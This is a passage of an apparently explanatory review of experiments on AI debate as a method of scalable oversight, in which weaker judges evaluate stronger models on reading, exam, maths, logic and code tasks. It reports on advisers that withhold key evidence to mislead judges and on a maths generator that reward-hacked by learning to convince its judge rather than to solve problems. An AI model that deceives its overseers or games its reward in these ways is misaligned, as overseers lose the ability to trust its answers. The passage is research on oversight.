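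Other findings are consistent with this. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the experiments, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotes. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debates contained 362 characters of new quotation per round, while debates with GPT-4 contained 127. More than a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Human debaters also helped judges more, as the accuracy figures in the previous section show, but they were better at both arguing and quoting.

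If rebuttals contributed much to judges' accuracy, longer debates should help. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high in longer debates, but weaker judges' accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Debaters write at the same time in the first round, so a one-round debate contains no replies. Kenton and colleagues infer that on QuALITY, pointing out an opponent's flaws may give no advantage, although that advantage is supposed to be the main attraction of debate.

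Khan and colleagues suggest instead that the wrong side becomes more persuasive in later rounds, and that better quotes from the right side would counter this. Their own data do not entirely fit this explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo, judging arguments individually, rated those for the wrong answer as less convincing with each round. All of this concerns model judges, and people may make better use of replies. No human judge in the survey reported usually deciding after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

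### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues also read every transcript in which a human judge gave the wrong verdict. Judges were wrong in 161 of 953 cases, including 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The percentages below show the main causes of these errors, and they add up to more than 100 because an error could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
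|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose its quotes poorly | 67% | 13% |
| That side did not respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotes could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer | – | 74% |
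| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% | 4% |

In two thirds of the debates that judges got wrong, the side with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly. Often the debater never used a line in the story that proved the answer or refuted the opponent. Another common fault was repeating a quote from an earlier round. Judges hardly ever went wrong by reasoning badly about the evidence they saw. In their smaller set of human debates, Michael and colleagues likewise attribute 46% of mistakes to the honest debater's poor use of evidence, more than to any other cause.

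Khan and colleagues take this as good news, since better debaters would presumably find better quotes. The easiest way to raise scores on QuALITY may therefore be to improve how debaters search the story, but an experimenter who did this would learn little about whether judges can follow a difficult argument.

In 26% of the mistakes, quotes could not easily show the right answer. Better retrieval would not help when a reader has to gather the answer from the whole story rather than a single line. Inadequate replies contributed to another 26%, which suggests that rebuttal matters in at least some debates, even if extra rounds do not raise average accuracy. But the researchers assigned these causes after learning the right answer, when it is easy to see which quote or reply would have helped. They also examined only the failures, and judges may have reached the right verdict in the other debates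 for different reasons.

### What an opponent adds

In the human experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and seeing more of the story can't explain the difference. By the end, judges had seen 3.5% of the story in debate and 5.8% in consultancy. Stories averaged 27,700 characters, so 3.5% is about one long paragraph. Judges saw more in consultancy because the human advisers quoted 402 characters per round, 40 more than the two debaters combined, and sessions averaged four rounds instead of 2.7.

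Michael and colleagues suggest that in a debate, a claim without a quote gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. A lone adviser has to back up everything with text because the judge has no reason to trust them. Having an opponent would help the honest debater in the alien-ship example, because an opponent who could find any mention of bounty hunters would surely quote it.

They print a debate and a consultancy on the same question, chosen to illustrate the difference. In *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the side with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge was soon 70% convinced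 of that answer. The other side quoted the Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. When the judge asked whether this meant Pashkov, the debater found a line in which he calls himself short and fat. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it.

In the consultancy, the adviser defended the wrong answer. The judge kept asking for more text, including the story's opening and closing lines, and the judge's confidence stayed near 50% for most of the session. The judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would quote. The adviser mentioned that the authorities had arrested the Cubans with a cache of weapons but left out the complaint about being framed, and the judge never reached the right answer.

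The choice of text might still explain debate's advantage, even though the amount of text cannot. The opponent in the Pashkov debate helped partly by retrieving a line that the adviser, who had the opposite motive, kept back. In this experiment, 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies happened because judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Arnesen and colleagues later found that two advisers who had not seen each other's speeches gave the judge most of the help that a debate did, which also supports this explanation.

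None of these experiments compared debate with a neutral search tool that shows the judge the same amount of text. That comparison would measure how much of the gain comes from retrieval, but it is fair only if someone can trust the tool. Debate is meant for cases where the only party able to search the material might be lying, and using two searchers with opposite motives is a plausible solution. The QuALITY results support debate as a way to retrieve evidence in such cases better than they support it as a test of reasoning.

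### Would there be a checker where oversight matters?

Kenton and colleagues object that verified quotes seem to contribute more to accuracy than the arguments do, and that people supervising a much stronger system may have no comparable tool. They also point out that the judge's ignorance is artificial. In their experiments, every judge model, including the weakest, did better when it read the article than when it judged a debate about it, so a supervisor who could read the text should do that instead.

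Khan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, but they expect useful debates to have it. They suggest that debaters could quote trusted sources, or use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. This seems right for a good deal of practical work. A program can check that a clause is in a contract or that an entry is in a server's log as easily as it can check a quotation from a science fiction story, and such documents may be far too long for anyone to read in full.

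The reply is weaker where the evidence is scattered or the source is in doubt. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for a scientific question that requires quoting from a large literature. The checker could confirm that a paper contains a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. They add that stronger models may know things from training that they cannot easily cite. Michael and colleagues have a similar concern about knowledge built up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition. A model that had learned from millions of scans which shadows are dangerous might be right about a new one but have no passage to quote as evidence.

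## What happens on exam questions when nothing is hidden from the judge?

On exam questions, the debaters and the judge see the same question and answer options, with no passage to quote, so a debater can persuade only by explaining why an option is right. If debate made judges more accurate here, that would be better evidence that they can learn from an argument than the QuALITY results are. Such a gain is also harder to achieve, because a judge who knows some of the subject can ignore the debaters and answer alone.

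### How researchers built MMLU and GPQA

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large test of four-option multiple-choice questions that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), most of the questions come from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams. Many require specialised knowledge, which makes them hard for most people but not necessarily for a model trained on the textbooks.

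GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues at New York University released in 2023, is much harder. According to Samuel Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about work in progress, people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Someone else from the writer's subfield had to be able to answer each question, and someone from a different scientific or technical field had to find it hard even with Google and tens of minutes to work on it. The questions tend to rely on difficult concepts and on working knowledge that specialists seldom write down.

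These checks resemble the ones for QuALITY, except that the second specialist replaces the untimed reader and the outsider with Google replaces the hurried one. The outsider lacks expertise rather than time, which is closer to the position of a person supervising a more capable system. GPQA was built partly for oversight research. According to Bowman, debate needed a test on which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters".

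The debaters also had to know the answers, and in 2023 they mostly didn't. GPT-4 with a search tool scored 39% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Bowman expected that full demonstrations with AI debaters on these questions would have to wait for better models.

### People with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues had already used MMLU in an oversight experiment with human participants, though not one involving debate. They followed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without expert help. The researchers then compare the participants' answers with those of experts, or in this case with the answer key.

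Five people answered 100 MMLU questions with a chatbot and then another 100 without it. The researchers left out one participant, who scored 84% unaided and so hardly needed an assistant. The other four averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the chatbot. The chatbot scored 57.2% when asked directly and 65.6% with the best prompting method. Combining the four people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 66.0% accuracy without the chatbot and 78.0% with it.

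The creators of MMLU had guessed that a committee of experts would score about 90%. With that as the upper end of the scale, the chatbot helped individuals close a little over half of the gap:

(75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90 − 57.2) = 18.2 ÷ 32.8 ≈ 0.55.

These people gained 18 points even though nothing was hidden from them and their assistant was no more accurate than they were. Bowman and colleagues report that participants learned to trust the chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Others started a new conversation for each option, asked whether it was true or false, and looked for inconsistencies. Most judges in debate experiments with models can't do any of this, because they only read a finished transcript.

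The set-up was closer to open consultancy than to debate, because the chatbot was not trying to mislead anyone. The chatbot still made people overconfident. Combined answers with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were right 81% of the time. The sample was very small, and participants saw the right answer after every question, which would be impossible in real oversight.

### The trials that came before QuALITY

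Khan and colleagues first tested debate on exam questions and switched to stories only after that didn't work. In their early trials, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU. Debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of them. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

The "ordinary prompting" score was the best result from four methods: asking the question directly, giving five examples first, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for a plan before the solution. Taking the best of four gives the baseline an advantage. If debate and the four methods were equally good, the best of the four would still beat debate by luck on about eight benchmarks out of ten. Debate's nine losses are therefore good evidence that it brought no large improvement, but weaker evidence that it did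 harm.

GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks without any examples, so Khan and colleagues tried GPQA to see whether debate would do better on questions that the judge found hard. GPT-4 scored below 40% on GPQA even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. But the debaters were GPT-4 too, and from reading debates, their impression was that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case. They give no accuracy figure for debate on GPQA.

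They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debating. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better judging debates than answering directly. They suspected it was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models, especially on GPQA.

Dan Valentine, a co-author, addressed both kinds of failure in comments on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that the transcript mostly adds noise to the judge's decision when the judge already does well alone, and that when the judge does badly, debaters with the same ability can't make valid arguments either.

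An invented calculation shows how much the first problem depends on the questions. Suppose reading a debate leads the judge to abandon 5% of the answers it would have got right and to correct 30% of those it would have got wrong. On questions where the judge alone scores 60%, accuracy rises to

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 69%.

On questions where it scores 90%, accuracy falls to

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%.

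Debate corrects wrong answers and overturns right ones at the same rates in both cases, but on the easier questions the judge starts with fewer wrong answers and more right ones. At these rates, debate lowers accuracy whenever the judge alone scores above about 86%.

Valentine doesn't regard the trials as strong evidence against debate. The team spent only a few weeks on them and trained none of the models, and better prompting or selection of arguments might have helped. Valentine also thinks debate could be useful for oversight even if a model can't improve its own answers by arguing with itself. A more relevant test would use GPT-4 as the judge and a much stronger model as the debaters, with nothing hidden from the judge, on tasks where the stronger model is far more accurate. If debate didn't help GPT-4 there, Valentine would count that as evidence against debate.

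### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using about five million model calls. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to two options. Besides the three tasks with a hidden text, they used five text tasks with nothing hidden (MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, a maths task and a logic task) and MMMU, a college-level exam with pictures. Like Khan and colleagues, they left out MMLU's business ethics questions because these lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

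In the main experiment, Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and adviser. Debates had three rounds, and for each turn the model wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Newer models have long superseded all of these.

Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on both the hidden-text tasks and the text tasks with nothing hidden. This is a low bar for the reasons given earlier. The comparison with the no-help baseline is more informative:

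| Judge | Debate against no help, text hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the picture exam, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and no help did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

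Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two judges in the middle rows, because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and because Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate has a small benefit or none when nothing is hidden from the judge. This seems right, but the evidence for even a small benefit is weak. The result for GPT-3.5 is one of four comparisons on the same tasks, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. It also pools five datasets, so the gain may not come from the exam questions.

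The number of questions also limits what we can conclude about any single exam. If a judge is right on 70% of 128 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about eight percentage points in each direction. Kenton and colleagues asked most questions twice with the options swapped, which narrows the interval somewhat, but a gain of three or four points on MMLU or GPQA alone would still be hard to detect.

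Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because developers train and test models largely on answering questions directly, which could make judging a debate an unfamiliar task. Some training in judging might help. Changing the prompt didn't help. Six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason step by step either lowered accuracy or had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that a weak judge that works through the problem itself pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

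The debaters' strength also seemed to matter less when nothing was hidden, since a judge who can work on the question directly depends less on how well anyone argues. In a separate tournament of one-round debates among five debaters, the judge was more accurate on the hidden-text tasks when the debaters were stronger. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less, though debaters with the right answer still had an advantage.

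### When the stronger model chooses its answer

The same study compares open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model chooses and the other opposes it. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges agreed with it more often in consultancy, where it had no opponent. The strongest judge was about equally accurate in both setups, and the weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

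But these averages combine two opposite effects. When Gemini Pro 1.5 had chosen the right answer, an opponent sometimes talked the judge out of it. When it had chosen the wrong answer, the judge was much more likely to notice the mistake if an opponent argued against it. Kenton and colleagues consider the second effect more important, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes during training teaches the model to repeat them. Which effect dominates depends on how often the model is wrong, and therefore on the questions. If the model answers nearly every question correctly, an opponent will mostly be arguing against right answers.

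Judges were also more likely to accept wrong advice in open consultancy than in ordinary consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average. In ordinary consultancy, the researchers make the adviser defend wrong answers on both easy and hard questions, and the judge may know the right answer to the easy ones. Tests with assigned answers may therefore make judges look better at catching a model's real mistakes than they are.

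### GPQA with an explanation for the debaters

Two of the nine tasks use GPQA. In one, everyone sees only the question and the two options. In the other, the debaters also see an expert's detailed explanation and can give the judge verified quotes from it. The judge's no-help baseline should be the same in both, apart from sampling variation, because the judge sees the same kind of question and options. GPQA is therefore the study's most direct test of what happens when researchers add a hidden text to exam questions.

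The expert wrote the explanation to show why the right answer is right, so, unlike a QuALITY story, it probably contains little that a debater could quote for the wrong answer. Both debaters learn from it which side is right, and the honest one can quote the expert's conclusion.

In an invented example, the question is what a reaction produces with a bulky base. According to the explanation, a bulky base gives product A, whereas a small base would give product B. The debater assigned B can quote "would give product B", and the checker will confirm that this text appears in the explanation. The opponent then quotes the whole sentence, so the judge can see who is right without knowing any chemistry.

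Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler, but think it was still hard enough for the models of the time. The larger problem is that any difference between the two versions is hard to interpret, because the explanation gives the debaters knowledge they may have lacked, gives the judge evidence that a debater can't fake, and favours one side. A gain could come from any of these. Letting the debaters read the explanation but not quote it would separate the effect of knowledge from that of verified evidence. A textbook chapter on the subject would favour the right answer less directly, but it might not contain enough to settle the question.

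### Newer exams and newer models

Some later studies use debates on exam questions for purposes other than oversight. Cao and Zhao, in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), had eleven models debate one another on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran debates on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set. They wanted to rank models by the number of debates won, so their win counts don't measure how much debate helps a weaker judge.

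*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did test oversight. Its main judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the advisers. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which is meant to challenge the strongest models.

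They had both advisers answer every question and kept only the 620 cases, across the two pairs, in which exactly one was right. Each wrong answer was therefore a model's real mistake, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads both advisers' arguments but the advisers never respond to each other. They also tested their own method, disagreement resolution, in which the advisers look for the point on which their disagreement turns and may change their minds. Averaged over both pairs of advisers and both judges, accuracy was:

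| Exam | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% |

Each debate presented two answers, one of which was always right, so guessing would score 50% on average. With debate, the judge averaged 49.2% across the three exams. The judge alone scored far lower, but apparently chose among all the options, so the gap between the two scores is a misleading measure of how much debate helps.

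A judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with the stronger adviser, Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking, would have been right in about 65% of these disagreements. That is higher than the average for any method, including disagreement resolution (62.1%). Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a subset in which each adviser was right about half the time. On that subset, debate averaged about 51% on GPQA and less on the other two exams.

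The choice of exam also affects whether exchanging arguments looks harmful. On GPQA, debate and double consultancy were about equal. Almost all of debate's deficit relative to double consultancy comes from SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where five rounds of argument may have been more than these small judges could follow. The judge's strength also mattered. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge on each exam did about six points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

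Disagreement resolution doesn't solve the problem for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99% of the time. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the advisers, who Jiang and colleagues assume are trying to find the truth.

Other recent experiments that hide nothing from the judge use questions from outside these exams, and their results are also mixed. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater on claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised the accuracy of a GPT-5.2 judge from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), but the accuracy of a Claude Sonnet 4 judge fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Elasky and colleagues found that, on code and visual puzzles, debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairs of models,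 and only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That condition fits the earlier failures on exams. In Khan and colleagues' trials on GPQA, the debaters knew no more than the judge. Jiang and colleagues' advisers were far more capable than their judges, but the judges apparently could not use the arguments well. None of these studies quite ran the test Valentine described. Jiang and colleagues came close when they added GPT-4 as a judge, but they compared debate mainly with other ways of using the advisers. To measure what debate adds, they also needed GPT-4's accuracy when it chose alone between the same two answers.

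## What do short, checkable answers in maths, logic and code change?

Researchers rarely have to argue whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, which is why Kenton and colleagues chose maths for their 2026 training study. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, starts with such problems because it argues that if training with debate can't improve answers a computer can check, it almost certainly won't improve answers to vaguer questions.

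The drawback is that the judge may be able to solve the problem or check the answer too, as with the earlier question of whether 2,021 is prime. Even a judge who can't solve it may find it easier to test a proposed answer than to come up with one. A short answer also leaves little to argue about. A debate over whether a program works ends if a critic names an input that makes it fail and the judge can trace what the program does with that input.

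### Making a wrong answer

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, has no answer options. To turn it into a debate test in 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short Python programs for each problem and ran them all. They kept one program that produced the right number and one that produced a wrong number, and the debaters argued over which was correct.

In an invented example, a baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells half the rolls. One program calculates the number left as 4 × 12 ÷ 2 = 24, and another as 4 × 12 − 2 = 46. The second program's mistake is one a model might really make, which is an advantage over wrong answers that researchers invent. But any judge who can do the sum will reject 46 without help. The method also compares only the final numbers, so it counts a program as right even if it reaches 24 by faulty reasoning.

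PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic problems. Each one lists some facts, asks whether a conclusion is true, and comes with a correct proof. Kenton and colleagues used the proof as the right option and made the wrong option by negating its statements, replacing "is" with "is not" and the reverse. Suppose the facts are that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore, and that every carnivore is not herbivorous. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Negating every statement gives these two options:

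| Correct proof | Negated version |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat. | Fae is not a cat. |
| Every cat is a carnivore. | Every cat is not a carnivore. |
| Fae is a carnivore. | Fae is not a carnivore. |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | Every carnivore is herbivorous. |
| Fae is not herbivorous. | Fae is herbivorous. |

The first line of the negated version contradicts the first fact in the problem. A judge can see this by comparing the two sentences, without following the proof or hearing a debate. Negating only the derived statements would also leave a contradiction, because the proof would include the claims that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore, and that Fae is not a carnivore.

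A person who reasons badly makes subtler mistakes than a mechanical negation. Someone might argue that Fae must be herbivorous because carnivores are not herbivorous and Fae is not a carnivore. The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, but a debater could defend it with some hope of success. The mechanical negation gives the debater on the wrong side very little to argue with.

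Judges still made mistakes on these problems. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong option. Eleven of the mistakes came from a logical error by the judge, and one came from poor arguments by the honest debater. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information.

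On QuALITY, by contrast, judges hardly ever reasoned badly about the evidence they saw, and most mistakes happened because the honest debater chose poor quotes. Better debaters would probably fix many of those mistakes, but they would do little to help a judge who has heard the right objection and can't follow it. But twelve transcripts are a small sample, and the judge was the same model as the debaters, so these debates are better evidence about that model's logic than about how a weaker judge copes with a stronger debater.

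### The search for harder problems

Elasky and Nakasako encountered the problem of easy questions in a study from February 2026. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The debaters wrote their own solutions and could take either side. Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. Judges generally did as well or better when they saw the solutions without arguments.

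In the programming debates between two copies of GPT-5-mini, both copies had written correct solutions 82% of the time, leaving few errors for the judge to catch. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suspect that a judge who watches two models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Faulty tests in the benchmark may also have contributed.

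For their next study, Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest problems whose answers a program could check. In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) list the sets they abandoned. ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the original ARC-AGI were too easy, while BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math had too many wrong labels.

They settled on CodeContests+, a collection of problems from programming competitions, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. They drew 1,000 programming problems and dropped those that timed out, which left 976. They also used all 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. A program had to pass hidden tests, and a puzzle solution had to match the correct grid exactly.

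Each of the five pairings had a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Working alone, the debaters solved about 61% and 63% of the puzzles, while the judges solved 29% and 13%. The gap was much smaller on the programming problems, where the debaters solved 65% to 74% and the judges 52% to 65%.

A proposer first wrote a solution. A critic, played by the same model, read it and chose whether to agree. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, and the judge labelled the solution right or wrong. The critic never had to argue for a side it thought was wrong, so this was a looser form of debate than in most earlier experiments. In open consultancy, the baseline, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

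### Scoring the judge with macro-F1

Accuracy can be misleading here because most of the proposers' solutions were correct. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on the labels "right" and "wrong" and averages the two scores. The score for each label is

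F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the label "wrong", a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution it approves. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge rejects 15 of the 30 wrong solutions and five right ones. It has an F1 of 0.87 for "right" and 0.60 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.73, and its accuracy is 80%.

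The second judge is thus ten points better in accuracy and 32 points better in macro-F1. This difference between the metrics matters when comparing these results with those of other debate studies, most of which report accuracy.

### When the critic helped

The table gives macro-F1 for the five original pairings and for three maths pairings that Elasky and colleagues added in the follow-up. The judge saw the solution in every condition.

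| Problems | Debater and judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence (open consultancy) | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
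| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points for both pairings on the puzzles and for the largest Qwen pairing on code. It made no significant difference for the other two pairings on code. The Qwen gain fell to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

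A reader of the follow-up objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges approve fewer solutions after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the large Qwen pairing on code, random guessing at the two observed approval rates would change macro-F1 by only about one point. Debate also improved plain accuracy, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and 7.6 points on code.

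Comparing debate only with open consultancy overstates how much debate helped on the maths problems. Elasky and colleagues count two of the three pairings as successes because debate beat open consultancy, but only the largest Qwen pairing did better with debate than when the judge saw just the solution. The gpt-oss judge did equally well either way, and the smallest judge did better with the solution alone. The proposer's defence misled the judge on these problems, so part of debate's gain over consultancy came from undoing that harm.

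In the three successful pairings on puzzles and code, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution with the critic's decisions to agree or disagree. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good. Every debater, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference did not predict which pairings succeeded.

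Elasky and colleagues also sampled transcripts to see how often judges who gave correct verdicts had checked the solution themselves. Judges in the successful pairings did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has better judgment and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so we can't tell from these data whether either alone would be enough.

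Other results make it less clear how much the judges were verifying. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. For the large Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues say that much of the gain likely comes from the judge copying the critic, which is a better classifier. Copying is useful when the critic is honest, but it offers no protection against a dishonest critic.

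Elasky and colleagues also tested how much the gain depends on a weak judge. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that had played the debaters, debate's lead on code fell from 14 points to about three. When they also used the simpler instructions, the lead was about two points and no longer statistically significant. Scores with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. The lead shrank because the stronger judge could evaluate solutions without a critic, so debate's measured benefit on the same 976 problems depends heavily on the judge.

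Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. This makes sense for problems with checkable answers, because once the critic has named a failing input or a square that breaks the puzzle's rule, the proposer can't say much in reply. But extra rounds did not help model judges on QuALITY either, so checkable answers are probably not the whole explanation.

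### Training debaters on maths

These experiments did not train the models, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both a generator, which solves a maths problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and was not trained. Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, with half for training and half for validation.

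The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the capability gap opened during training.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the generator with the same judge but no critic. The judge approved more and more of its solutions, while the share that were correct rose, peaked and then fell. The generator was learning to convince the judge instead of learning maths, an example of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct solutions stayed near its peak.

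Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the slightly higher peak, where the 45% of the gap mentioned earlier was recovered. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so won't know when to stop training. The estimate of the peak is also less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The test compares four training runs with a critic, most of which used different word limits, with three runs without one.

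In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped further, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. With the reply, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critic alone. Later rounds of debate may therefore seem useless on many benchmarks because the judge can check the first objection without them.

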